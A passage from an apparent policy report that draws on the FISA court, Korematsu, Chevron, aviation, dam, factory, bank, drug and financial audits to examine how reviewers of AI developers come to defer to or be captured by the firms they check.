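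Horowitz investigated that one case only after it had become a political scandal, so it can't show how common such errors are. His office therefore set out to compare 29 other applications, from eight FBI field offices, with the files of supporting documents that the FBI was supposed to keep. In March 2020 it reported that the FBI could not produce the file for four of the applications, and that the other 25 all contained apparent errors or unsupported statements, about 20 each on average.

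By the time of the final audit in September 2021, the Justice Department and the FBI had told the court about 209 errors in the 29 applications, of which the department considered only four material. By that judgement, at least 25 of the applications contained no material error. But checking an application against its own file finds unsupported claims more reliably than missing facts, and the worst problems in the Page applications were missing facts. The audit makes it less likely that most applications were as bad as those about Page, but it doesn't show how many left out something important.

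In 2000 the government admitted errors in about 75 applications. The FBI responded in 2001 by requiring the supporting files that the auditors later found missing or incomplete. The official record for that earlier period shows no rejections.

The approval rate was therefore misleading in both directions. It didn't show that the court changed or turned back a good share of what the government first proposed, so calling the court a "rubber stamp" is unfair. But those changes gave little protection when the government withheld facts. The second problem matters more to someone who wants to know whether a surveillance order rests on the truth, because a court that asks good questions can still approve a misleading application.

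### The reforms and their effects

After the Page report, the court ordered the FBI to explain how it would make its applications accurate, and it appointed an outside lawyer to assess the FBI's response. The FBI announced more than 40 corrective measures. The court temporarily barred officials from working on new applications if they were under disciplinary or criminal review over the Page applications. The Justice Department set up an internal audit office at the FBI.

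In 2024 Congress required lawyers to give the judge a written analysis of the weaknesses in any application that targets an American. Walton's letter suggests that the court's staff had already been doing this for years, including when judges approved the surveillance of Page. The law also required the government to swear to the facts in its applications, which addresses the source of the problem more directly.

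Applications fell from 1,372 in 2017 to 391 in 2021 and 257 in 2025. The FBI may have stopped asking for surveillance it couldn't justify, which would be an anticipated reaction. But the decline began before Horowitz reported, and the pandemic probably contributed to it.

The court changed or denied 31% of drafts in both 2017 and 2021, 25% in 2023, and 39% in 2025. The rise may have occurred because the court became stricter, its staff had more time for each case, or the remaining cases were harder. Whatever the reason, only further back-checks could show whether the FBI had become better at disclosing inconvenient facts.

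In 2015, Congress tried to make the court's proceedings less one-sided. It required the court to name outside lawyers who could argue against the government or advise on technical questions, and it required the government to publish the court's significant legal interpretations. The judges decide when a case needs one of these lawyers, and they appointed none in 2023, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts.

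A court can reach a different result when someone argues against the government. From 2006 the surveillance court repeatedly let the government collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. In 2015 a federal appeals court heard a challenge from the American Civil Liberties Union and ruled that Congress had never authorised the programme. Opposition doesn't guarantee this result, though, since a lower court had heard the same challenge and sided with the government.

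### Deference in an emergency

Judges have also deferred in open court, with opponents present, when the government claimed an emergency. In 1942 the US army forced about 120,000 people of Japanese descent to leave the West Coast, and the government sent most of them to camps. Most were US citizens. Fred Korematsu, a citizen from California, refused to go, and a court convicted him.

In *Korematsu v. United States* (1944) the Supreme Court voted six to three to uphold Fred Korematsu's conviction for violating an army order that excluded Japanese Americans from part of the West Coast. The majority said it could not reject the army's judgement that there was no quick way to separate disloyal people from loyal ones. Justice Robert Jackson objected in his dissent that no court had taken evidence on whether the order was necessary, so the justices had only the word of the general who issued it.

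The general's word was unreliable. He had claimed that people on the coast were signalling to enemy ships, but the FBI and the Federal Communications Commission had investigated and found no support for this. Some government lawyers wanted to warn the Supreme Court, but their superiors weakened the warning so much that the justices learned almost nothing from it. A federal judge overturned Korematsu's conviction in 1983 because of what the government had concealed, and in 2018 the Supreme Court said that the 1944 decision had been wrong from the start.

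The same day it ruled against Korematsu, the Court decided that the government could not keep detaining a citizen it admitted was loyal. The government had announced the end of the mass exclusion one day earlier. This is the pattern Dahl described, in which the Court refuses the government once refusal no longer obstructs anything important.

*Korematsu* is an extreme case, and deference wasn't the only reason for the decision, since racism also shaped the policy and its reception. But it shows why a reviewer should demand evidence for a claimed emergency. If an AI developer said it must release a model quickly because a rival was about to release a worse one, the reviewer would need to check the claim about the rival as carefully as the claims about the model.

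### Chevron and its end

For 40 years American judges also had a formal rule for deferring to government agencies about what the law meant. Under *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), if Congress had clearly answered the question, the court applied that answer. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the court accepted any reasonable interpretation by the agency.

The Supreme Court ended this rule in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), in which fishing companies objected to paying for the government's observers on their boats. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. They can still learn from an agency's reasoning, and Congress can still explicitly give an agency discretion.

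The same choice arises when a reviewer checks whether an AI developer has followed its own safety framework. Suppose the framework promises "adequate" safeguards. A reviewer following *Chevron* would ask whether the developer's reading of "adequate" was reasonable. Under *Loper Bright*, the reviewer would decide for itself what the word required, so the developer could fail the review even if its own reading was reasonable.

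In *Chevron in the Circuit Courts* (2017), Kent Barnett and Christopher Walker tried to measure how much difference such a rule makes. They collected 1,558 agency interpretations of statutes, all reviewed by federal appeals courts in published decisions from 2003 to 2013 that mentioned *Chevron*. Agencies won 77% of the time when judges applied *Chevron*, 56% when judges gave the agency only as much weight as its reasoning deserved, and 39% when judges decided without deference.

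The gap between 77% and 39% may greatly exaggerate the effect of deference. Judges often had some choice about whether to apply *Chevron*, and could make it after deciding who should win. Suppose that in 100 cases judges would side with the agency 68 times whatever the rule was. They cite *Chevron* in 58 of those 68 cases, because it makes the opinion easier to write, and in 17 of the 32 that the agency loses. Agencies would then win 77% of the cases with deference (58 of 75) and 40% of those without it (10 of 25). These rates nearly match what Barnett and Walker found, even though deference changes no decisions in the example.

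The bias could also make deference look less powerful than it was. An agency that expects deference may adopt bolder interpretations and lose some cases that a more cautious agency would have won. People with weak objections may not sue, which removes cases the agency would probably have won. Barnett and Walker's figures are therefore good evidence of how often agencies won under each approach, but weak evidence of how many decisions the approach changed. To measure how much an AI reviewer defers, researchers would need to compare its decisions on similar cases under different rules, which they can't do while the decisions are secret.

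### When deferring makes sense

One respectable reason for courts to defer is expertise. In her dissent from *Loper Bright*, Justice Elena Kagan gave the example of a law regulating proteins, where someone must decide which chains of amino acids count as proteins. She thought the Food and Drug Administration would decide this better than a court. Similarly, an AI developer often knows far more than its reviewer about how it trained and tested a model.

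When a developer has more expertise than its reviewer, most of the reviewer's objections can be wrong even if the reviewer is usually right. Suppose 20 of every 100 models are unsafe. The developer recognizes all 80 safe models but mistakes 10 of the unsafe ones for safe, so it is right 90% of the time and wants to release 90 models. A reviewer working alone would correctly judge 80% of the safe models and 80% of the unsafe ones. It would object to 16 safe models and 8 unsafe ones among those 90, so two-thirds of its objections would be wrong.

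If this reviewer defers to the developer, it lets through 10 unsafe models. Acting on its own judgement, it lets through only 2 but also blocks 16 safe ones. Refusing is worthwhile if releasing an unsafe model does more than twice as much harm as blocking a safe one. The less accurate reviewer should therefore still refuse when the danger is serious enough, because the developer's mistakes are all releases of unsafe models.

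Deference can also make sense when one kind of mistake is harder to correct than the other. A court that wrongly strikes down a law may prevent Congress from dealing with a problem for decades, whereas voters can replace legislators who pass a bad law. Where a mistaken refusal is hard to undo and a mistaken approval is easy to correct, the reviewer should need strong evidence to refuse. With AI releases, a mistaken approval is often harder to undo. A developer can release a safe model a month late, but it can't recall one whose internal parameters it has published for anyone to copy.

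The other main defence of deference is legitimacy. Thayer thought courts should defer to legislators partly because the constitution had given them the decision. Voters can also remove legislators, and agencies answer to an elected president. An AI company has a right to run its business, but the people its model might harm did not elect its managers and can't vote them out. Legitimacy therefore gives a reviewer of AI developers much less reason to defer than it gives a judge.

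### What courts have that auditors often lack

Courts can defer to officials to some extent because they have other safeguards against mistakes. Judges usually give public reasons, hear from both sides, and keep their jobs whatever they decide. The table shows how far other reviewers share these safeguards.

| Reviewer | Gives public reasons | Hears opponents | Has secure tenure |
|---|---|---|---|
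| Ordinary federal courts | Usually | Yes, in most cases | Yes, judges serve for life |
| Surveillance court | Only for significant legal rulings, since 2015 | Rarely | Yes, its members remain federal judges |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | No | Not as far as outsiders know | No comparable protection is public |
| Contracted AI evaluator | As far as its contract allows | Not usually | No, it depends on new contracts |

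When courts publish their reasons, others can find their mistakes. Published opinions allowed Whittington to recount the early cases, and later lawyers to identify exactly what the majority in *Korematsu* had taken on trust. Critics cannot check the reasoning of a reviewer that announces only "approved". Published reasons also show when a court is deferring, because a judge has to say whether she agrees with an agency or merely finds its view reasonable.

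Secure tenure protects federal judges who refuse a request, since nobody can dismiss them or cut their pay for an unwelcome decision. But the surveillance court's members had that protection and still approved the applications about Carter Page. Job security can make reviewers willing to object, but they may still not know what the applicant has left out.

Opponents can help with that if they have access to the facts. Lawyers for Page who saw only the application could not have corrected the FBI's account, but Page himself could have said that he had worked with another agency. The government could not warn him that it planned to listen to his calls, but AI developers have no such reason to exclude every opponent from a review. They could let an independent team with access to the test results argue against each release before the reviewer decides. The surveillance court's experience in 2023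 suggests making this automatic, because its judges could choose whether to hear from an outside lawyer and did not appoint one all year.

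## How safety certifiers have relied on the firms they certify

Safety certifiers can examine the aircraft, dam or factory they are judging, whereas the judges who approved the surveillance of Carter Page had only the FBI's account of the facts. But certifiers still often take many of their facts from the company that wants the certificate, and three disasters show how this can go wrong.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

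The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new type of airliner before American airlines can carry passengers in it. It certified the first 737 MAX in March 2017. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board.

In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down while the pilots fought to raise it. Boeing had added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines affected how the plane handled. MCAS acted on a single sensor, and most pilots did not know the software existed.

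The FAA could have refused to certify the plane, but it had delegated much of the checking to "authorized representatives", Boeing employees with permission to act on the agency's behalf. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report*, which the committee's Democratic staff wrote in 2020, traces what these employees knew:

- In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes a response within four seconds. Four representatives knew about this evidence, and the investigators found no sign that any of them told the FAA.
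- In 2013 a representative agreed that Boeing should avoid presenting MCAS as a new function, which the company feared would mean higher costs, more certification work and more pilot training.
- In 2016 a representative raised concerns inside Boeing about MCAS activating repeatedly and acting on faulty sensor data, the two problems at the centre of both crashes. Boeing did not deal with them properly, and the representative did not tell the FAA.

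Boeing was not required to share the simulator result, and both Boeing and the FAA maintained that the certification had complied with the regulations. A careful reviewer who checked only for compliance could therefore have approved the plane.

Boeing also influenced how closely the FAA examined MCAS by not classifying it as a safety-critical system, a label that would have attracted more scrutiny. An AI developer has similar influence if the tests a reviewer examines depend on the developer's own judgement that a model falls below a risk threshold.

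The representatives had reason to keep quiet, since Boeing employed them. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents felt "undue pressure", and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. But better information might not have been enough, because FAA managers sometimes overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request, including over lightning protection on another aircraft, the 787.

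Only one party's staff wrote the congressional report, though much of its evidence comes from Boeing's own documents. The FAA's head, Stephen Dickson, denied that the certification system was broken but conceded that it could improve, according to Good Morning America. Delegation doesn't always fail, since flying became much safer during the decades when the FAA relied on delegates. It failed in this case because Boeing employees decided what the FAA needed to know.

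### The Brumadinho dam

On 25 January 2019 a dam holding back mining waste collapsed near Brumadinho in Brazil, killing 270 people. The dam belonged to Vale, one of the world's largest iron ore producers. Four months earlier, the Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, a German certification company, had declared the dam stable.

TÜV SÜD, a private contractor, could halt operations at the Brumadinho dam by refusing to sign its declaration of stability. Owners of such dams must send Brazil's mining agency a declaration from a specialist auditor twice a year, and without one they must stop operating the dam, as Último Segundo's *Justiça alemã decide se TÜV Süd responderá por tragédia em Brumadinho* (2026) explains.

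Its engineers reported many problems to Vale in August 2018, according to *English-Language Summary of the Last Safety Audit of the Failed Dam* (Emerman, 2019). Cows had damaged most of the drainage tubes, and some of the siphons were installed upside down. Earlier audits had pointed out these faults, but Vale had not corrected them.

The engineers also distrusted the data they received. Another firm managed the instruments that measured water pressure inside the dam. Some readings put the water above the ground surface, and many others were missing. The movement detectors had all been badly installed, and their data were worthless.

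The engineers nevertheless used the water-pressure data to calculate the dam's *factor of safety*, which is its strength divided by the load on it. A dam fails when the factor drops below 1. They got 1.09 and passed the dam because the result was above 1.05, a threshold that was meant to cover errors in the method of calculation and did not cover errors in the data. At 1.09, the dam would fail if its true strength were about 8% lower than the estimate. Emerman points out that Canadian guidelines recommend at least 1.5, at which the dam would fail only if its true strength were about a third lower.

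The audit included 17 safety recommendations, which Vale called routine and claimed to have dealt with, according to Insurance Journal's *Brazil Miner Vale Knew Its Tailings Dam Had Higher Risk of Collapse* (2019). TÜV SÜD did not make them conditions of its declaration, which it issued the following month. After the collapse, Vale repeatedly told the public that an independent auditor had declared the dam sound. The word "stable" conveyed none of the engineers' doubts, and by Emerman's reading of the audit, TÜV SÜD had claimed only that the factor of safety was above 1.

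There is evidence that commercial pressure affected the decision. Fox News (2019) quoted a TÜV SÜD email from May 2018 predicting that the dam "won't pass". According to Estado de Minas' *Brumadinho* (2026), documents from the same month, cited in a lawsuit against TÜV SÜD, show employees warning that it could lose contracts with Vale if it refused. Fox News also reported that Vale had already fired two firms that would not certify the dam. If so, two firms had refused, and the public saw only the approval that followed. Coast's customers could similarly shop for a lenient medical review board.

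Vale may also have misled its auditors. The US Securities and Exchange Commission accused the company of manipulating safety audits and obtaining fraudulent stability certificates (SEC, 2022). Vale denied this (Insurance Journal, *SEC Sues Brazilian Miner Vale Over ‘False and Misleading’ Claims About Safety*, 2022), and the case ended in 2023 with Vale paying $55.9 million, according to the enforcement database NYU SEED. But deception can't fully explain the approval, because TÜV SÜD's engineers had recognised that the instrument data were unreliable.

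TÜV SÜD denies legal responsibility. It says that the dam was stable when it signed the declaration, that its subsidiary followed Brazilian rules, and that government inspectors found no safety problems two months before the collapse. A court in Munich began hearing the engineers in December 2026 and will probably rule in 2027. The declaration gave outsiders little assurance, whatever the court decides about liability, because it rested on measurements the auditors themselves did not trust.

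Brazilian police arrested two TÜV SÜD engineers four days after the collapse. When the next declarations were due that spring, owners of more than 50 mining dams failed to provide one, and the mining agency stopped operations at those dams. Auditors had probably become stricter after seeing that a wrong approval could lead to arrest, but tighter government rules also contributed.

### The Ali Enterprises factory

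On 11 September 2012 a fire at the Ali Enterprises clothing factory in Karachi, Pakistan, killed more than 250 people. Three weeks earlier, the Italian auditing company RINA had certified that the factory met SA8000, a voluntary international standard for working conditions that includes fire safety.

RINA had less power than the FAA or TÜV SÜD. It could withhold the certificate but could not close the factory. The certificate mattered mainly to foreign buyers, who wanted evidence about conditions in a factory they did not inspect.

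Outsiders also know less about what the auditors saw. RINA relied on a subcontractor, and campaigners later filed a complaint alleging that both companies failed to detect and act on safety faults, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *NGO coalition files OECD complaint with Italian NCP against auditor RINA* (2018). Survivors described barred windows and locked exits. An inspector would not have needed secret data to notice barred windows, so dependence on the factory's managers is a weaker explanation for any missed faults here than at Boeing. But auditors of this kind usually rely on announced visits and managers' records, and an exit open during a visit may be locked the next day.

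The campaigners asked RINA to publish its audit report. Clean Clothes Campaign's *Complaint filed against Italian auditor for ignoring fatal flaws in garment factory* argues that contracts between auditors and their clients should not prevent such disclosure. Without the report, outsiders cannot tell whether the auditors missed the faults, saw them and passed the factory anyway, or never visited the relevant parts of the building.

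RINA defended its actions, as Just Style's *Auditing firm RINA defends actions over fatal Ali Enterprises fire* (2018) reported. A Pakistani court convicted two men of arson in 2020, but arson doesn't explain why so many workers couldn't escape. The complaint went to mediation under legally unenforceable guidelines for multinational companies. According to Clean Clothes Campaign's *Faulty Pakistan factory audit*, RINA refused to sign an agreement that would have paid the families and required it to improve its audits.

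### Steam-boiler inspection

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) recommends the TÜV model for AI and recounts how the TÜV bodies began. In 1865 a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery, killing one person, and more than 20 business owners responded by founding an association to inspect and insure boilers. TÜV SÜD traces its own history to that association, so anyone who recommends the model also has to explain what went wrong at Brumadinho.

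One difference is that the association insured boilers as well as inspecting them, so it could lose money by passing a dangerous one, whereas TÜV SÜD risked losing a client if it refused to certify the dam.

The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in Connecticut in 1866, also both inspected and insured boilers. Its inspectors climbed inside boilers, tapped the plates with hammers and tested for weaknesses with water pressure. The company's journal, *The Locomotive*, regularly printed how many defects they found, how many of those were dangerous and how many boilers they condemned. They condemned very few boilers but found many defects, and that sort of record makes rare refusals believable.

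It is hard to say how much inspection contributed to the later decline in boiler explosions, because engineers also got better steel and agreed on standard designs, and electric motors replaced many steam engines. Boilers were also easier to insure than AI. They exploded often enough for insurers to estimate the risk, and an explosion usually affected one site. Koivula and Tlaie acknowledge that AI would be harder to insure because its risks could be global.

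### Resident examiners in large banks

US regulators assign teams of examiners full time to the largest banks, often inside the banks' offices. The examiners can demand almost any record and order a bank to fix problems, and their agencies can impose fines or restrict the bank's business. Anthropic has compared its embedded evaluators to these examiners.

There is good evidence that bank supervision makes a difference. Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, compared similar banks that received different amounts of attention from supervisors because of their size rank within their districts. The more closely supervised banks took less risk, without growing more slowly or earning less. The New York Fed is itself a supervisor, but the comparison is sensible because a bank's rank depends partly on which other banks are in its district.

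The examiner's strictness also matters. State and federal examiners take turns inspecting many smaller American banks on a fixed schedule, so each group rechecks banks the other has rated. In *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), Sumit Agarwal and colleagues used this rotation to compare how the two groups rated the same banks. Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners, which suggests that a bank's rating depended partly on which group inspected it.

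Examiners who work inside a bank can still miss important problems. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6 billion on trades by a unit in London. Dozens of federal examiners worked there, but a Senate investigation found that the bank had told them little about the trades, and that the examiners had failed to follow up when reports left out information about the unit.

Wells Fargo's examiners had the information but did too little with it. Their agency admitted in a 2017 review that by early 2010 they knew of about 700 complaints that employees were cheating to meet sales targets. Regulators did not penalise the bank over its sales practices until 2016, by which time employees might have opened two million accounts without customers' permission.

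When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve concluded in its own review that supervisors had seen serious problems but had not forced the bank to fix them quickly enough. Customers could not have known this, because US law keeps examiners' findings confidential. Supervision can therefore make banks safer on average while giving the public almost no information about a particular bank.

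### Drug review

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) refuses far more often than most safety reviewers. Until 1962 a company could start selling a new drug if the FDA did not object within a fixed period, normally 60 days. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept the sedative thalidomide off the American market by repeatedly telling the company that its application was incomplete. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in other countries. Congress then required companies to get approval before selling a drug and to prove that it worked.

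The FDA still depends on companies to run the trials. But it obtains data on individual patients, its statisticians repeat the analyses, and its inspectors visit trial sites and factories. If the evidence falls short, the agency sends the company a letter listing what is wrong.

Leonard Sacks and colleagues at the FDA examined 302 applications for new drugs submitted from 2000 to 2012. The agency approved 151 of them, or half, on the first attempt. It approved another 71 after the companies resubmitted them, typically more than a year later, and had not approved the other 80 by the end of the study.

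Refusing a drug is relatively easy for the FDA because it does so routinely and the company can return with better evidence. Officials are also more likely to be blamed for a drug that kills people than for a useful one that arrives late. Critics argue that this makes the agency too cautious, which would be the opposite of the problem at Brumadinho.

The FDA's reasons for refusing applications are better evidence of whether it makes good decisions than its high refusal rate, because a reviewer who tossed a coin would also refuse half of them. Sacks and colleagues found that many applications failed because companies had not established the right dose or had measured the wrong outcomes, and other experts can check for these faults.

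The public often did not see those reasons. Peter Lurie and colleagues compared 61 of the FDA's letters with what companies announced. In 18% of cases the company issued no press release, and in another 21% the release mentioned none of the agency's reasons. The FDA began publishing large numbers of these letters in 2025.

The FDA often refuses to approve drugs, but this does not protect it from pressure. In 2021 it approved aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, although none of its 11 outside advisers had endorsed the evidence that the drug worked. Congressional investigators later criticised how closely FDA staff had collaborated with the manufacturer, Biogen. Biogen stopped selling the drug in 2024.

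### What a collection of disasters can show

The 737 MAX, Brumadinho and Ali Enterprises are well known because hundreds of people died. Investigators rarely write reports about dams that auditors correctly passed, so these cases can show how review fails, but they can't be used to estimate how often it fails.

Suppose auditors certify 10,000 dams and two collapse. Perhaps 10 of the dams were dangerous and one in five of those collapsed, or perhaps 200 were dangerous and one in 100 collapsed. The auditors passed 20 times as many dangerous dams in the second case, but the number of collapses is the same. Someone would have to inspect a random sample of certified dams to find out which case is true.

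The choice of successes is also biased, since people remember boiler inspection and drug review for their good reputations. Comparisons within one industry, such as between state and federal bank examiners, are more reliable than comparisons between dam certification in Brazil and drug review in the United States.

### Features that separate the two groups

With that caution, the table compares the six kinds of review on four features that might explain the difference.

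| Reviewer | Own measurements | Standing presence | Legal duty | Consequences of a wrong approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAA, 737 MAX | Limited; Boeing employees did much of the checking | Mainly through Boeing employees | Yes | Public criticism and new legislation |
| TÜV SÜD, Brumadinho | Visual inspection, but other firms' instrument data | No | Yes, the law required its declaration | Arrests, and a lawsuit still undecided after seven years |
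| RINA, Ali Enterprises | A subcontractor's audit | No | No, the standard was voluntary | Criticism and a complaint that courts could not enforce |
| Boiler insurers | Yes | No, but regular visits | Not at first | Paid for damage from explosions |
| Bank examiners | Can inspect records directly | Yes | Yes | Public criticism |
| FDA | Repeats analyses and inspects sites | No | Yes | Public criticism |

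The FAA failed despite having a legal duty, and the first boiler inspectors succeeded without one, so a legal duty does not distinguish successful certifiers from failed ones. Such a duty can still give a reviewer the right to demand information and stop a company from operating without approval.

Keeping reviewers permanently on site helps only if they control what they examine. Boeing's representatives worked inside the company every day, but Boeing paid them and they did not pass on what they learned. The examiners at JPMorgan were independent and still missed the London trades.

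Independent measurement better distinguishes effective certifiers from ineffective ones. Boiler inspectors and the FDA could test important claims themselves. The equivalent for an AI reviewer would be to run its own tests on the model the developer plans to release, or at least to examine the raw results of the developer's tests.

A certifier has a financial reason to refuse when the penalties for a bad approval are large and likely enough to outweigh the business it would lose. Arthur Andersen collapsed after auditing Enron, but most certifiers face much less risk. The plaintiffs in Munich want more than €600 million from TÜV SÜD. Suppose a certifier would lose a €1 million client by refusing, and a disaster would expose it to a €600 million claim. If it expected to pay one such claim in ten, it would do better financially to refuse whenever it thought the chance of disaster was above 1.7%.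 If it expected to pay only one in a hundred, it would profit from approving whenever it thought that chance was below 17%.

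## How the choice and payment of auditors affects what they report

TÜV SÜD's engineers found serious faults in the dam at Brumadinho, but the company still declared it stable. An auditor can be good at finding faults but bad at reporting them, and the accounting researcher Linda DeAngelo's 1981 definition of audit quality covers both. *Measuring Audit Quality*, by Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, quotes her definition as the probability that auditors both "discover a breach in the client's accounting system" and report it.

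Suppose an auditor finds 90% of serious faults but depends on its client for income and reports only 30% of those it finds. It reports 27% of all serious faults (0.9 × 0.3). A less skilled but independent auditor that finds 50% and reports 95% of those would report about 48%. Finding every serious fault would raise the first auditor's share only to 30%, while reporting twice as many of the faults it already finds would raise it to 54%.

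If 20% of the models under review are unsafe, a model still has a 15% chance of being unsafe after a clean report from the skilled auditor, and a 12% chance after one from the independent auditor. Neither report is very reassuring, which is a reason to want auditors who are both skilled and independent. Skill and independence can also affect each other, because an auditor that doesn't intend to report a fault has little reason to look for one.

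### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state's High Court introduced a system in 1996 that requires heavily polluting factories to submit yearly audits of their emissions. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor. To guard against false reports, the state regulator recertified auditors every two years and could strike off any who filed them. The system also barred firms from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row.

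Even so, factories, auditors and the regulator agreed that the audits were unreliable. Factories reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480 at the time) for an audit, but measuring a typical textile plant's pollution properly cost about 40,000. Many auditors therefore can't have been taking all the readings they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. They took all 473 eligible plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly chose about half for the new rules, which ran for two years:

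- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

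Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in smoke, but back-checks showed that 59% exceeded it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the back-check readings. The auditors had apparently been making up numbers that would not attract attention.

Auditors reported much more honestly under the new rules. Across all pollutants, they falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit under the old rules, and about 5% under the new ones. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new rules. This makes it unlikely that the improvement came just from attracting more honest firms.

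About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules were also polluting less than plants under the old rules, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. For organic waste in water, that would be a drop of roughly 43 milligrams per litre; the legal limit was 30. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules, and it falls to 0.11 if the top 1% of readings are capped. Duflo and colleagues think those readings were genuine. The reduction was clear for water but not for air. It came mostly from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the limit hardly changed.

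The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for the dirtiest plants. In the year before the experiment, about one plant in ten had its water or electricity cut off at least once. Paying AI evaluators differently might make their reports more honest without making developers safer, if nobody acts on them.

The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant under the new rules got all of them. Reported pollution jumped when auditors' pay began to depend on accuracy, which suggests that linking pay to accuracy had its own effect, but the researchers had not randomised the timing of that change. They also argue that the changes depend on each other, because a higher fee, for instance, would do little if a plant could still choose a lenient auditor.

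### Competition among vehicle inspectors

New York State licenses private garages to test whether cars pollute too much. Drivers choose the garage, and a garage that passes their cars may keep their repair business, which may be worth thousands of dollars a year. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million of these tests at 11,423 garages.

Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars and were more likely to lose the customers they failed. New garages, which had few regular customers, responded to competition with the most leniency. Each extra competitor made garages more lenient, up to about the sixth.

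Garages don't choose their locations at random, so drivers in crowded markets could have cleaner cars. Bennett and colleagues judged this very unlikely to explain the result. They also found that competition increased leniency more for cars whose test results were easier to manipulate, a pattern that cleaner cars would not explain.

Encouraging more firms to evaluate AI models could therefore make reviews worse if developers choose among them. But competition may do less harm where outsiders read the results closely. Investors study company accounts, whereas hardly anyone except the driver cares about a car's certificate. *The existence and effect of competition in the audit market* reports that research has found mixed evidence on whether competition harms the quality of financial audits.

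### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Enron, a Texas energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding debts and inflating its profits. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was one of the five largest accounting firms in the world. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $52 million, more than half of it for consulting and other non-audit work. Koivula and Tlaie argue that Andersen ignored the misreporting to avoid upsetting a valuable client.

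Andersen had people who could find the problems. Carl Bass, a partner in the group that advised on difficult accounting questions, objected to some of Enron's methods. Enron complained about him, and in early 2001 Andersen removed him from its Enron work. In DeAngelo's terms, Andersen was more likely to discover a fault than to report it.

Auditors may favor clients for reasons other than money. Psychologists such as Max Bazerman have argued that auditors who become deeply involved with a client can't stay impartial even if they try. If so, changing how they are paid might do little. The Gujarat auditors responded strongly to new incentives, but they visited each plant for about three days a year, while Andersen's staff had desks at Enron. An AI evaluator embedded at a developer is in a position more like that of Andersen's staff.

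Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which stopped auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, also wanted companies to change auditors regularly. Congress did not require this, and companies still pay their own auditors.

### What inspections of auditors have found

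The 2002 act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects auditors' work and publishes reports on each firm. The PCAOB's most widely quoted figure is the deficiency rate, the share of inspected audits in which the firm had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The table shows this rate for the four largest firms (the "Big Four") combined and for three individual firms. The figures come from Ho and Flook (2026), *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*.

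| Auditor | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Four combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| Ernst & Young, one of the Big Four | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |

Across all the firms it inspected, the PCAOB reported a deficiency rate of 46% in 2023 and 39% in 2024. These figures overstate how often ordinary audits fall short, because inspectors mainly pick audits that look risky. A deficiency also doesn't necessarily mean that the company's accounts were wrong, as the board notes in its report on Deloitte (PCAOB (2026)).

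The sharp fall in inspection findings in 2025 is hard to interpret. Ernst & Young credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) estimates a 1 in 14,000 probability that chance explains the Big Four's improvement, and suggests that the PCAOB may have become more lenient. The SEC had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. Firms can also challenge draft findings in private. The last two reports were dated weeks after the others, which might mean that the board or the SEC removed some findings.

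The article describes this as speculation. BDO and Grant Thornton also improved, and BDO's rate had already dropped a long way in 2024, before the new board members arrived. But either better auditing or weaker inspection would lower the published rate. A second team could help show which was responsible by re-inspecting a random sample of the 2025 audits without knowing what the first team concluded.

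### Whether reputation and liability keep auditors honest

Defenders of the present arrangement reply that auditors who cover up faults risk damage to their reputations and expensive lawsuits. DeAngelo argued that large auditors have more to lose than small ones.

Suppose an auditor has N equally valuable clients, and one of them wants it to hide a fault. The auditor will lose that client if it reports the fault, but will lose all N if it hides the fault and someone later exposes the cover-up. If the chance of exposure is q, an auditor that hides the fault loses qN clients on average, so hiding it is in the auditor's financial interest only if q is below 1/N. That threshold is 1% for an auditor with 100 clients and 25% for one with four.

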